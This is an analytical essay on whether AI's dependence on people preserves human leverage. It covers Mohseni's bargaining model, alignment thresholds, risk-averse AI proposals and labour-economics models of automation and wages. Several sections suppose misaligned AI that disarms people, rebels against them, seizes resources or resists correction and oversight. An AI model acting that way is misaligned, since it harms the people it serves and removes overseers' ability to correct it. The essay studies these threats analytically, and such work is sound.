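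The strongest objection to the oil comparison is that countries with a lot of oil may have been undemocratic for other reasons. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods, in some cases back to 1800, and did not find that they became less democratic as they relied more on oil. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that an effect does appear after the 1970s, when many governments took control of oil income that had previously gone to foreign companies. If they are right, AI profits that stay with private companies might weaken democracy less directly than profits that go to a ruler, though the companies could still use the money to gain political influence.

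Norway is a counterexample to the claim that such a curse is inevitable. It was already a stable democracy when it found large amounts of oil, and its voters kept control of the income. Voters might keep control of the income from AI too, if their democracy taxed AI companies before most jobs disappeared. But even an oil-rich dictator needs people to serve as soldiers, police and officials, and they can refuse orders. AI that could also do those jobs would remove this limit on a dictator's power, so the comparison with oil is too optimistic in this respect.

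### Dependence in the other direction

People are also coming to depend on AI, which can weaken their position even if AI needs them as much as before. In Emerson's terms, people's power advantage is

*D*(AI on people) − *D*(people on AI)

where "AI" stands for whoever controls the systems or, if they pursue goals of their own, for the systems themselves. Suppose a town threatens to cut off a data centre's electricity, which would cost the owner $50 million. At first the town would lose $10 million in taxes and wages. Some years later its hospital, water supply and payment system all run on the data centre's AI, and a shutdown would cost the town $80 million. The owner's loss has not changed, but the threat is much harder to believe. These figures are invented.

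Net dependence matters because refusing to cooperate hurts both sides, and the side that would lose less can usually hold out longer. It is only a rough guide, since a town might accept a loss of $80 million to prevent something worse. Mutual dependence also does not cancel out. Emerson points out that two parties who need each other badly can each have a lot of power over the other. People's reliance on AI therefore threatens their leverage most if it grows while AI's reliance on them shrinks.

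Loss of skill makes the reliance harder to reverse. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. Before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so something else may have contributed to the fall. But it suggests that a hospital that stopped using AI could do worse, at least for a while, than before it adopted AI.

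People may lose skills before AI can replace them. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and workers to invest less in abilities that they think machines will soon have. A student who expects software to diagnose every faulty computer has little reason to spend years learning to do it. If too few people learn, data centres will have to rely on the software even when a good technician would do better.

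People can depend on AI without depending on any one supplier. A hospital that can switch between several companies' systems gives none of them much power over it, just as English labourers gained from having several landlords to choose from. That protection would disappear if the companies acted together, or if switching took so long that patients would die in the meantime.

Emerson describes four ways in which the weaker side can restore the balance. It can want less of what the other side offers, find another source for it, make the other side value the relationship more, or form a coalition that deprives the other side of alternatives. For people who depend on AI, finding another source could mean keeping enough doctors and engineers in practice to run essential services without it. Their skills would make it easier for people to refuse, though maintaining them might look wasteful while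 the AI works well. Workers in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model have a similar reason to learn skills useful elsewhere, because employers coerce them less when they have better alternatives.

Emerson separates these changes from what he calls cost reduction, in which the weaker side adjusts its values so that giving in hurts less. For example, a council that resented following an AI system's advice might come to see its own judgment as unnecessary. It would feel less pressure but be no better able to refuse the next demand.

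## How much dependence people would need

Emerson's theory does not quantify how much dependence is enough. Mohseni uses a formal model to work out how much AI would have to depend on people for a peaceful deal to leave people better off than they were before AI.

### Bargaining and fallbacks

The model uses a bargaining theory that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. In it, two parties can gain by agreeing. Each party's *disagreement point* is what it gets if bargaining fails, and it won't accept less. Nash's solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over their disagreement points.

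Suppose a technician and a data centre can earn $100 from a repair, and neither gets anything without a deal. They split the money evenly, because the product of their shares is largest at 50 × 50. If the data centre could earn $40 without the technician, they would split only the remaining $60 evenly, so the data centre would get $70 and the technician $30. If the data centre could also make the technician lose $20 whenever talks fail, the technician would get only $20, even though nobody carries out the threat.

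Later versions of the theory add *bargaining power*, a weight for advantages that the disagreement points leave out, such as patience or speed. If the data centre had nearly all the weight, it could make the technician do the repair and also pay almost $20. The technician would prefer this to losing the full $20, but would still be worse off than if the two had never met.

People's *pre-AI baseline* is how well off they were before AI. Bargaining guarantees them only their disagreement point, which can be worse than that baseline because a breakdown with a powerful AI could take away things they already had. Mohseni's argument rests on the possibility that people strike a bargain and still end up below their baseline.

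### The parts of the model

People and AI divide a fixed stock of resources. People get a share *x*, and AI gets the rest. The outcome depends on these quantities:

- Human productivity, *s*, is how much people can do with a given amount of resources. Their payoff is 1 − *e*^(−*sx*), so each extra unit helps them less than the one before. Before AI, people had all the resources and *s* was 1, which gives a baseline of about 0.63. AI raises *s*, and people can then reach the same payoff with a share of only *xₕ* = 1/*s*.
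- AI capability, *κ*, is how much AI achieves of its own goal with each unit of resources.
- The threshold share, *x̄*, is what people must receive to keep up the labour, institutions and infrastructure that AI uses.
- AI independence, *θ*, is the fraction of its productivity that AI keeps if people receive less than *x̄*. At 0 it can achieve nothing without them, and at 1 it loses nothing.
- Alignment, *α*, is the weight AI gives to people's payoff instead of its own goal, from 0 to 1.
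- The cost of conflict to people, *δ*, is the fraction of their baseline that they lose if bargaining fails. The cost to AI, *γ*, is the output it loses, as a fraction of the most it could produce.
- AI's bargaining power, *p*, also runs from 0 to 1.

The model requires only that AI systems act as if they pursue goals and that each side's actions affect the other. The AI systems do not need to have feelings or negotiate formally.

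### When a deal can beat the baseline

An AI with no alignment gives people resources only to keep itself productive. With a deal it produces *κ*(1 − *x*), and with all the resources but no help from people it produces *κθ*. It gains from the deal only if

*κ*(1 − *x*) > *κθ*, which means *x* < 1 − *θ*

So 1 − *θ* is the most it would ever give. People need more than *xₕ* to beat their baseline, and they must receive at least *x̄* or the AI gets nothing for its payment. A deal that leaves both sides above their baselines therefore exists only if

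*θ* < 1 − max(*x̄*, *xₕ*)

Suppose, for illustration, that *s* is 5 and *x̄* is 0.1. People then need 20% of the resources to be as well off as before, so exchange can protect them only while *θ* is below 0.8. If *θ* is 0.85, the AI would give up at most 15% of the resources, which is less than people need.

The AI's capability doesn't affect this condition, because a more capable AI gains more from people's help but would also achieve proportionally more without them. An extremely capable AI that could not repair its own computers would have as much reason to pay for repairs as a weak one. Higher human productivity does help, because people can then live well on a smaller share. If *s* rose to 10, the limit on *θ* would rise to 0.9 but no higher, since people would still need a tenth of the resources to keep working.

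People can also gain leverage by being able to impose costs. The condition then becomes

max(*x̄*, *xₕ*) < 1 − *θ* + *γ*

provided that *γ* is no larger than *θ*. In the example, if *θ* were 0.9, people would need to be able to destroy more than a tenth of the AI's potential output. If the AI did not need them at all, they would need to be able to destroy more than a fifth.

Here capability does matter, because *γ* is a fraction of what the AI could produce. Suppose people can always destroy 3 units of output. For an AI with a capability of 10, this is 30% of its potential output, which is enough to protect people even if the AI doesn't depend on them at all. For an AI with a capability of 100, it is 3%, which is far too little. Mohseni does not call a relationship a partnership if it rests only on threats, since the AI would do better if people did not exist. The AI would also have a reason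 to disarm people, much as PATCO's slowdowns gave the government a reason to plan for a strike.

### What a strong bargainer leaves

Even if a good deal is possible, people may not get it. Suppose that the AI in the example depends on people completely and has nearly all the bargaining power, and that a breakdown would leave people with 0.32, half their baseline of 0.63. The AI offers the smallest share that keeps them working, which is a tenth of the resources and gives them a payoff of 0.39. They accept because refusing would leave them worse off, even though 0.39 is far below their baseline.

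In general, as the AI's bargaining power approaches its maximum, people get the larger of their disagreement payoff and the payoff from the threshold share. The AI would produce nothing without them, but that dependence only requires it to keep them able to work. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's coerced workers are in a similar position, because their employer has made refusing a bad offer worse than accepting it.

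With less one-sided bargaining, people in the same example do much better, at least while the AI needs them:

| AI independence (*θ*) | People's payoff if bargaining power is equal | AI bargaining power above which people fall below 0.63 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.49 | Any |

At a *θ* of 0.7, a deal that beats the baseline still exists, but two equally strong bargainers would not choose it. People can therefore lose out well before AI becomes independent enough to make such a deal impossible.

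Mohseni finds the same gap across a much wider range of settings. In 16,384 combinations of the model's quantities, a deal that would put both sides above their baselines without alignment existed in 62.3%, but bargaining produced one in only 36.8%. These figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities. Mohseni also follows one imagined path on which AI's capability, independence and bargaining power grow together. People fall below their baseline when *θ* is about 0.34, although a deal that would keep them above it remains possible until *θ* reaches 0.67.

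### Suppliers who compete

The analysis so far assumes that people bargain as a single group, which they rarely do. If AI can buy the same input from several identical groups, each group has a reason to undercut the others. The price falls until every group gets only its disagreement payoff, however badly AI needs the input. This payoff is below people's baseline if a breakdown in bargaining would harm them at all.

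Only a chokepoint prevents this. A union of technicians could form one if nobody outside the union could do the repairs. A company or government that controlled the supply of advanced chips could also form one, but the gains would go to that company or government.

Mohseni calculates an example in which 5% of the population controls what AI depends on. This elite needs no alignment to stay above its baseline until *θ* passes 0.92. The other 95% need an alignment of 0.81 to stay above theirs when *θ* is 0.5, and 0.96 when it is 0.9. This gap comes from assuming that the majority has less bargaining power than the elite and would lose more in a conflict. If the majority matched the elite on both, it would need no alignment at a *θ* of 0.5. Competition between suppliers is one reason to expect the majority to have less bargaining power, so organising could in principle narrow the gap.

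### Alignment after dependence

Once *θ* reaches 1, an AI with no alignment loses output on every unit of resources it leaves to people and gets nothing back. Unless people can impose large enough penalties, only an AI's concern for them can keep them above their baseline.

Leaving people the share they need costs the AI *κxₕ* of its own output and gives people a payoff of *b* = 0.63. The AI is willing to do this only if the benefit to people, weighted by *α*, is at least as large as its own loss, weighted by 1 − *α*. Rearranged, this gives

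*α* ≥ *κxₕ* / (*κxₕ* + *b*)

With *xₕ* at 0.2, the alignment required is at least 0.76 for a capability of 10 and at least 0.97 for a capability of 100, however the gains are split. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, the requirements rise to 0.84 and 0.98.

An alignment of 0.76 depends on the units chosen for the two payoffs, so a developer could not measure it in an existing model. Mohseni therefore relies only on the trend that the more an AI could achieve with people's resources, the more it must care about people to leave those resources alone. This trend is the same in any fixed units.

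### Whether dependence fades

Mohseni assumes that *θ* rises with capability and that the costs people can impose shrink relative to AI's output, so the model does not show that AI will become independent. A capable AI can still depend heavily on people. HardwareDx, for example, relies on technicians for every repair. Because capability cancels out of the condition for a good deal, people could keep their leverage over a very capable AI for as long as it depends on them this heavily.

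Thompson (2025) offers a rival, more hopeful account of what dependence can do in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*. The paper considers an AI that cares nothing for people and is too strong for any government to punish. If people cannot escape it, a patient AI still takes only part of what they produce, because people who lose everything have no reason to produce as much again. Suppose that taking everything yields 10 this year and 2 in every later year, while a moderate tax yields 6 every year. The AI prefers the tax if it values next year's income at least half as much as this year's. Thompson expects AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan.

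Even an AI that has only one chance to take what people have may need to bargain, since it cannot steal goods that do not yet exist. People can choose to produce only enough to live on until the AI pays them in advance.

Thompson's results conflict less with Mohseni's than they seem to, because Thompson asks whether people avoid catastrophe, while Mohseni asks whether they end up better off than before AI. A taxed population can survive and still be much poorer, like the people in the example who get 0.39. Thompson also applies the reasoning to an AI that enslaves people. Such an AI would feed them, educate them and give them medical care when this increased their output.

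Both models also require that people produce something AI wants. Thompson suggests that people might bribe a self-sufficient AI to do less harm, for example to pollute less. But it is unclear what they could offer an AI that needed nothing from them.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask whether dependence on people could make AI systems more aligned over time. In their model, copies of an AI system share software and computers, so a single failure can disable many at once, and people help to restore them. If people favour systems that have helped them, helpful systems are more likely to be restored and can spread even though helping uses up resources.

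This works only if people can tell which systems have helped them and if those systems cannot easily restore themselves. Checking which systems have helped takes effort, and everyone benefits from the result, so people may leave it to others. If nobody checks, AI can depend on people and still gain nothing by treating them well. However, Lo and Zhao also find that AI systems that cannot restore themselves do not drive people to extinction in their model, because a shrinking human population leaves AI more exposed to failures. Dependence may therefore help people survive even where it does not protect their standard of living.

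### Goals that have a limit

The claim that AI would need near-perfect alignment depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. Under this premise, as AI becomes more capable, the value it gets from an extra unit of resources grows without limit relative to what that unit is worth to people at their baseline.

This rests partly on instrumental convergence, the idea that resources and power are useful for almost any goal, so very different AI systems would seek them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the leading defences of this idea, including mathematical theorems about power-seeking, do not establish a version strong enough to show that AI would disempower humanity. Mohseni's premise also requires more than the basic idea, because resources could help with almost any goal and still become less useful to an AI that already had plenty.

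Growth could also weaken the premise. If AI makes people more productive as fast as it becomes more capable, the required alignment stops rising. In the example, raising both *κ* and *s* tenfold leaves the requirement at 0.84 for an AI with nearly all the bargaining power. Mohseni accepts this but points out that people will always need some land, food and energy, and that growth gives an indifferent AI no reason to provide them.

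The results depend heavily on whether the value of AI's goal is assumed to grow with its capability. Mohseni looked separately at settings where AI was highly independent, had strong bargaining power and could do people great harm. The median alignment required in these settings was 0.98 if the value grew and 0.51 if it did not. When the value did not grow, no setting required more than 0.9.

Developers might be able to give AI goals that are easier to satisfy. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AI systems to value each extra dollar less than the one before, as most people do. In one example, an AI thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it. If it valued every dollar equally, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to dissuade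 it. With the risk aversion they propose, about $394 is enough, or roughly 10 cents a day.

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) offers early evidence that such training is possible. Training that used a written description of the desired character instead of labelled examples made AI agents more risk-averse on tests in a format they had not trained on.

The payments work only because a rebellion might fail. Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that an AI almost certain of winning would still rebel, so they propose paying earlier, weaker systems to help align the more powerful ones that follow. In Mohseni's terms, risk aversion makes a modest threat more effective, but people still need to be able to make one.

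### More than one AI

Most of Mohseni's results treat AI as a single party, which may be too pessimistic. Rival AI systems that wanted to work with people could bid against each other, as English landlords did after the Black Death. In the model, such competition raises people's share to as much as 1 − *θ*. If *θ* were 0.5, people in the example could get half the resources and a payoff of 0.92. If it were 0.9, they could get only a tenth, however many systems bid, because no system would offer more for people's help than that help is worth to it. Copies of one model, or systems run by one company, might not compete at all.

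Thompson finds that competition also gives an AI a reason to take less from people if they can move part of their production to the territory of an AI that takes less. This also requires AI to want what people produce, and it gives little protection to people who cannot move or whose rulers cooperate with each other.

Having many AI systems also creates problems that a single one would not, since the systems that leave the least for people may be the ones that spread.

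### The choice of baseline

The optimists' hope that people will gain from their relationship with AI implies that deals should be judged against the world before AI. Mohseni does not claim that this is the right standard. Many more deals would count as successes under a weaker standard, such as survival, and fewer would under a stricter one. In the example, people with 21% of the resources would be slightly better off than before AI, but many people would consider it unfair for the AI to keep the other 79%.

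The baseline also treats humanity as one person with one payoff. The average payoff could rise while most people lost out, for example if a small elite controlled the chokepoints.

People may also care about being able to correct AI, which a measure based only on resources leaves out. Mohseni adds this in an extension where no amount of consumption could make up for losing all control. Suppose people give control and consumption equal weight, the AI is achieving its goal as fully as it can, and it has nearly all the bargaining power. The AI then accepts full human control only if its alignment is at least 0.5 when that control gives people a 50% chance of correcting it, or at least 0.67 when correction is certain. Better oversight therefore requires an AI that cares more about people, because the AI loses more to correction. This result does not depend on insatiable goals, so even an AI with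 modest goals would need some alignment.

### Would AI leave people alone?

Even if AI stopped needing people, it might have no reason to harm them. *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) proposes letting AI systems own property and make contracts so they can pursue their goals without rebelling. In the discussion below the post, Barnett argues that as people lose influence, AI will find it easier to eliminate them but will have less to gain from it. He compares people to today's hunter-gatherers, who control so little of the world that they rarely get in the way of anyone else's plans.

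Barnett also compares people to the many wild animals that people kill unintentionally when they clear forests or put up buildings. He expects people to fare better because they can negotiate and may be able to enhance their own abilities. AI systems may also adopt rules that protect weaker parties, since each system could one day be weaker than its successors. Even in less than ideal cases, he thinks people could have something like a comfortable retirement and be no worse off than if AI had never existed, though he says he has not fully defended this view.

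The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that such rules are stable among people largely because most people want to follow them. AI systems without that motive would obey only rules that somebody could enforce. He also argued that people would have less and less to offer in a negotiation, so the best deal they could get would keep getting worse.

Mohseni accepts part of Barnett's argument. If AI can get everything it wants without affecting what people have, people lose nothing when bargaining fails, so *δ* is 0 and they keep their baseline. In the example, this would protect them even from an AI with nearly all the bargaining power, since they could refuse any offer worth less than 0.63 and end the partnership without becoming poorer than before.

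But an AI can make people poorer without attacking them. It may outbid them for land, energy and materials, as Noah Smith feared data centres might. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether AI will compete with people for resources. Hunter-gatherers are a discouraging precedent, because they lost most of their land to farmers who wanted it, even though they posed no threat.

### If AI remains a tool

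If LeCun is right that AI will stay subservient, its owners take its place in the model. Then *θ* measures how well the owners can do without everyone else, and *α* measures how much they care about everyone else. Mohseni concludes that this moves the alignment problem from machines to people without solving it.

The same equations could still give a better result. Many owners have friends and relatives who do not own AI, so few would have an alignment of zero. One person can also consume only so much, although some people may want unlimited power. Courts can fine owners, governments can tax or imprison them, and voters can replace politicians who protect them, so *γ* may be much larger for a company than for an AI system that no government can control.

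These consequences restrain owners only while somebody is able and willing to impose them. Mohseni makes a similar point about laws that would protect people after their other leverage is gone. If AI systems enforce the laws, people's safety depends on how much those systems care about people. If humans enforce the laws, people's safety depends on whether the owners can replace the enforcers.

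## The cost of a substitute and the value of human work

An owner who can replace a worker has little reason to pay that worker more than the replacement costs. Suppose a repair robot costs $60,000, lasts 12,000 working hours and needs $3 an hour for upkeep and energy. The purchase price comes to $5 an hour, so the robot costs $8 an hour in all. If it works at half a technician's speed, the owner needs two robot-hours to replace one human hour, which costs $16. A technician who asks for $20 an hour is likely to lose the job, even if each repair saves thousands of dollars.

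This ceiling can fall even if the technician's work stays the same. If the robot's price halves, replacing an hour of human work costs $11. If the robot also works at human speed, the cost falls to $5.50. Competition between technicians can push the wage below the ceiling. If the ceiling drops below what technicians need to live on, they will have to leave the job or find another source of income.

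A machine that can do a job puts no pressure on wages until it is cheap enough. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, cite an estimate that people will remain cheaper for decades at some tasks that computer vision can already do, even if the cost of automation halves every year. A cost that halves every year falls about a thousandfold in ten years, so the estimate can hold only for tasks that are now extremely expensive to automate.

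### What comparative advantage guarantees

Noah Smith's hope that people will keep well-paid jobs rests on *comparative advantage*, an idea from trade theory. A party has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less to do that task than others would. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith imagines a unit of computing power that can produce $1,000 of value as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces only $200 in the same time. The AI is five times as productive at medicine, but using it there would produce $1,000 less than using it for engineering. If the AI does the engineering and the person sees the patient, together they produce $2,200.

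The argument depends on a limit on AI that does not apply to people. Smith compares AI to a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but still employs one because his own time is limited. For AI, the limit is computing power, which human brains don't use. Smith expects the argument to hold however cheap computing power becomes, because a richer society would find ever more valuable uses for that power. If income reached $10 million per person, he suggests, rich people would readily pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment.

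Smith makes an exception for energy, since both people and computers need it. If companies could easily turn more energy into more computing, they might bid up the price of energy until people could not afford fuel or food. Farms similarly use most of the Colorado River's water and sometimes leave nearby households short. Smith thinks governments would probably prevent the worst outcome. He also thinks energy may not be the main limit on computing, because the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years while energy prices have changed little.

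Smith's example shows that the doctor and the AI's owner can both gain from dividing the work, but not what the doctor will earn. Suppose five human appointments do as much good as one with the AI. Patients will then pay the doctor at most a fifth of the price of an AI appointment. While a unit of computing costs $2,000, nobody uses it for medicine, and the doctor can charge up to $200. If the price falls to $50, she can charge no more than $10. She is still relatively better at medicine than at engineering, and employing her still saves some computing, but she cannot live on her wage.

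Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, objects to Smith that trade can benefit both sides while its terms get steadily worse for one of them. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* adds that the theory of comparative advantage also leaves open how many jobs there will be. Smith's argument therefore requires the price of computing to stay high, which depends on how the rest of the economy changes as computing becomes abundant.

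### When AI can do every kind of work

In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) assumes that AI developers eventually find a way to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing, using robots where necessary, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. He separates *bottleneck* work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from *supplementary* work, which does not. Producing energy is probably bottleneck work, while hospitality and design may be supplementary.

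In this economy, Smith's division of labour cannot last for bottleneck work. Suppose medicine is a bottleneck, and AI does all the engineering while people do all the medicine. Engineering then grows with the supply of computing, but medicine is limited by what the available doctors can do. Medical care becomes scarcer and more expensive relative to everything else until using AI for medicine is worthwhile too. Eventually AI works in every bottleneck, though people may work there too.

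If all work is a bottleneck, output is then

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + Σ *cᵢHᵢ*)

where *Q* is the total amount of computing and *A* is the value of one unit of it. *Hᵢ* is the number of workers with skill *i*, and *cᵢ* is the computing needed to replace one of them. Each worker earns *Acᵢ*, the value of the computing that their work saves. People in supplementary jobs that nobody has automated earn less than their replacement would cost, since otherwise somebody would replace them.

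Wages do not fall to zero, because computing always has another use. As computing becomes abundant, its value settles at a constant level above zero. Smith is therefore right, in this model, that abundant AI does not make human work worthless, but the price of computing does not keep rising as he expects. Restrepo's extension to scientific research is closer to Smith's view. If AI also speeds up science, the equations imply that wages keep rising with knowledge, although total output rises faster.

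In both versions, workers' share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second for a human brain, 10²¹ for all the world's computers, and perhaps 10⁵⁴ for the long-run limit on computing. By these estimates, eight billion brains can still perform at least 80,000 times as many operations per second as all the computers. Workers' share of income would take a long time to disappear if replacing a worker took as much computing as a brain performs, but it would shrink much sooner if AI could do the same job with far less.

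A small share of a huge economy can still be a good income. Restrepo shows that total wages would be at least as high as in an economy with no AI, because workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before. In a competitive market, nobody could get them to work for less. This result holds only if skill and computing are the only scarce inputs. Workers in the zone would also need land and energy, and would have to outbid data centres for them. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of both, and that wages and income from land combined would not fall. This is less reassuring for people who don't own land, because wages alone could still fall.

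In their commentary, Thompson and colleagues call the benefit to workers "much less assured". Restrepo's baseline is an economy without computing, whereas people today already work alongside a lot of it. Wages have tended to fall when automation took over the tasks in which workers were most expert. The owners of AI companies might also gain so much political power that workers no longer receive the full value of what they produce.

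Restrepo expects wages to adjust gradually if a shortage of computing limits automation. If a lack of technical knowledge limits it instead, a single breakthrough can suddenly cut a profession's pay. Workers who do the last tasks that AI cannot do may earn very high wages, but most of that premium comes from scarcity and disappears when AI learns those tasks.

### A collapse that follows rising wages

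Korinek and Suh (2024) study that path in more detail in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do everything people can do). They divide all work into tiny tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs for each. As technology improves, machines can do harder tasks. Automation makes people more valuable at first, because every task contributes to the final product and none is a good replacement for another. Machines do the easy tasks cheaply, and people concentrate on the rest.

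Automation eventually leaves too many workers for the tasks that remain. Some of them have to compete with machines, and everyone's wage falls to what a machine would earn. This happens once the automated share of tasks reaches

*K* / (*K* + *L*)

where *K* is the amount of capital, such as computers and robots, and *L* is the amount of labour. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, there is ten times as much capital as labour. Wages rise until machines can do a little over 80% of tasks, and then drop by about 85%. They reach the bottom when machines can do 91%, so wages collapse while people still have 9% of tasks to themselves.

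The race between automation and investment decides whether this happens. More machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable, while more capable machines leave fewer of those tasks. Simulations by Korinek and Suh give very different results depending on which is faster:

| What happens to automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and some tasks always remain | They keep rising as output grows by about 2% a year |
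| Machines can do everything within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Machines can do everything within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| A burst of automation leaves a long tail of hard tasks | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |
| As in the first row, but production also needs a resource in fixed supply | They peak after about 10 years, and labour stops being scarce after 25 |

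These simulations are illustrations, and the dates depend on the numbers the economists chose. The last row is the most troubling for the optimists, because people lose their advantage even though there are always tasks that only they can do. The fixed resource, which could be land or minerals, limits how many machines the economy can build to work alongside people.

Current economic evidence does not yet show which row is closest. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reported in February that an AI model had matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's test of realistic job tasks, but that AI's effects on the economy remained "muted". The article gives no figures for AI's effect on wages or hiring. It attributes the gap partly to test tasks being tidier than real work and partly to bottlenecks moving. For example, if AI gets better than Epoch's staff at preparing questions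 for a podcast, the staff can spend more time on asking good follow-up questions during the recording.

Steady or rising wages in the jobs most exposed to AI would not refute the pessimists, because in Korinek and Suh's model wages rise for much of the period before they collapse. A better warning sign would be workers moving into a shrinking set of tasks while machines took over the tasks they had just moved into.

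### How much a bottleneck is worth

The optimists' best hope is a function that AI needs and cannot perform. Economists often describe such cases with a constant-elasticity production function:

*Y* = [*aH*^*r* + (1 − *a*)*M*^*r*]^(1/*r*), where *r* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

*H* is human work, *M* is work by AI, and *a* is the weight on human work. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one can replace the other. If both earn what they add to output, then

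human share / AI share = [*a*/(1 − *a*)] × (*M*/*H*)^((1 − *σ*)/*σ*)

When *σ* is below 1, people and AI are poor substitutes and the exponent is positive. As AI becomes abundant, the human share rises towards one, because the supply of human work limits production. When *σ* is above 1, the exponent is negative and the human share falls towards zero. At exactly 1, the shares do not change.

Suppose that *a* is 0.5, human work stays at 1, and AI work grows from 1 to 100:

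| Substitution | AI work | Human share of income | Total wages | Output lost if everyone stops working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor (*σ* = 0.5) | 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 100% |
| Poor (*σ* = 0.5) | 100 | 99% | 1.96 | 100% |
| Good (*σ* = 2) | 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 75% |
| Good (*σ* = 2) | 100 | 9% | 2.75 | 17% |

Wages are higher in the case where people's share of income is only 9%, because total output is about 15 times as large as in the case where people are a bottleneck. Pay can therefore rise even as people's share of income falls. However, this result is optimistic for workers because the formula keeps the role of human work fixed while AI grows. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages collapse because machines take over that role.

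The last column measures dependence, which is closer to what this debate is about. If people are a bottleneck, a general strike stops all output. If they are good substitutes for abundant AI, a strike reduces output by 17%, even though the strikers earn more than they did before AI became abundant. Under Restrepo's assumptions this figure falls towards zero, which is why he writes that "we would not be missed". People in such an economy could be well paid but have almost no economic leverage to defend their pay.

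Nobody knows the value of *σ* for human work and AI as a whole, and it could change. Diagnosing a faulty machine is a poor substitute for swapping its cable, so a data centre needs both. But a robot that could swap cables would be an excellent substitute for the technician. Korinek and Suh model this distinction by treating tasks as poor substitutes for one another, but machines as perfect substitutes for people within any automated task. An essential task gives people leverage only while machines cannot do it, or can do it only at great expense.

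Their model does allow for the optimists' best case. If there is an endless supply of hard tasks and automation proceeds at a moderate pace, labour's share of income approaches one. If automation outruns investment, the share approaches zero. The optimists therefore need enough tasks to remain beyond automation to keep most people busy.

### New tasks

Technology has always created work as well as destroying it. In 2018 Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo built a theory on this, in which automation takes tasks from workers while innovation gives them new ones. If the new tasks arrive fast enough and people do them better than machines, demand for labour can last indefinitely.

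History supports this side of the argument so far. Smith points out that nobody worked in digital media marketing or as a dance therapist in 1950. Despite decades of automation, the median American earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation. Nearly everyone once did the same few jobs on farms, and people now do far more kinds of work.

Korinek and Suh accept that innovation creates new jobs but doubt that these jobs contain anything fundamentally new. Writing instructions for AI systems became an occupation only recently, but it consists of tasks people could do long before: deciding what they want, writing it down, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. If AI can do every part of a new job, it can in principle do the job as soon as the job exists.

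People would still have an advantage if they learned new work faster than machines. Some jobs depend on knowledge nobody has written down, such as how to restore an antique clock, and AI would need practice to acquire it. Korinek expects even this advantage to be brief, because one machine's experience can be copied to others, while each human apprentice has to start again. New tasks therefore offer lasting protection only if they keep including something AI is slow to learn.

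### Services that people want from people

The cost of a substitute limits wages less directly when customers care who does the work. Spectators watch athletes partly to see people struggle and succeed, so Thompson and colleagues find it hard to imagine computing replacing athletes. A robot that plays better soccer may draw its own crowd, but that crowd would not be watching a person struggle and succeed, so the robot's price puts no direct limit on a player's wage.

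Korinek lists several such sources of demand. Patients may want a therapist who has felt pain, and parents may want somebody who can really care about their children. Believers may accept a religious ceremony only if a person performs it. People may also have to judge whether AI systems behave as society wants. He expects this demand to last longer than other obstacles to automation, such as the time it takes to build enough machines, customers' distrust of them, and laws that reserve some jobs for people.

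Economic growth could make this kind of work more important. As people get richer, they tend to spend more of their income on health care, education and entertainment. Korinek and Suh find that if society reserved enough "nostalgic jobs" for people, such as those of priests and judges, wages could keep growing even after machines could do everything.

Restrepo doubts that the preference for human work would survive a large enough difference in quality. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch". Most would probably choose the AI doctor, though they might still want a nurse to hold the child's hand. The preference seems more secure when people are paying for the human presence itself than when they mainly want a result.

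Demand for human work may also support fewer people than optimists hope. If millions of former drivers and accountants trained as therapists, competition among them could lower fees even without competition from machines. Like human pianists, they would have little leverage over AI systems.

### What happened to working horses

Horses are the usual example of workers whom technology made obsolete, but for a long time it made them more productive. From about 1750, English canals let a horse pull roughly 50 times as much weight as it could in a cart, and the boats still needed something to pull them. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, demand for horses held steady or grew, although some people had expected it to fall, because cheaper transport led people to move far more goods.

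Tractors and motor vehicles took over the pulling that horses and mules had done. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) reports almost 26 million horses and mules on American farms in 1920, 14.5 million in 1940 and fewer than 3.4 million in 1958, including some that did no work. The decline sped up, from 44% over the first twenty years to 57% over the last eight. By 1956, about two-thirds of the farms that still worked their animals did so on fewer than ten days a year.

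Cost is much of the reason that replacement can take decades even when the technology works. A substitute that is cheaper on a large farm may be too expensive on a small one. A 1943 study in the American South found that for some tasks a tractor cut operating costs per acre by up to half compared with mules. But animals lasted longest on small southern farms, where labour was cheap and a tractor would have stood idle most of the time.

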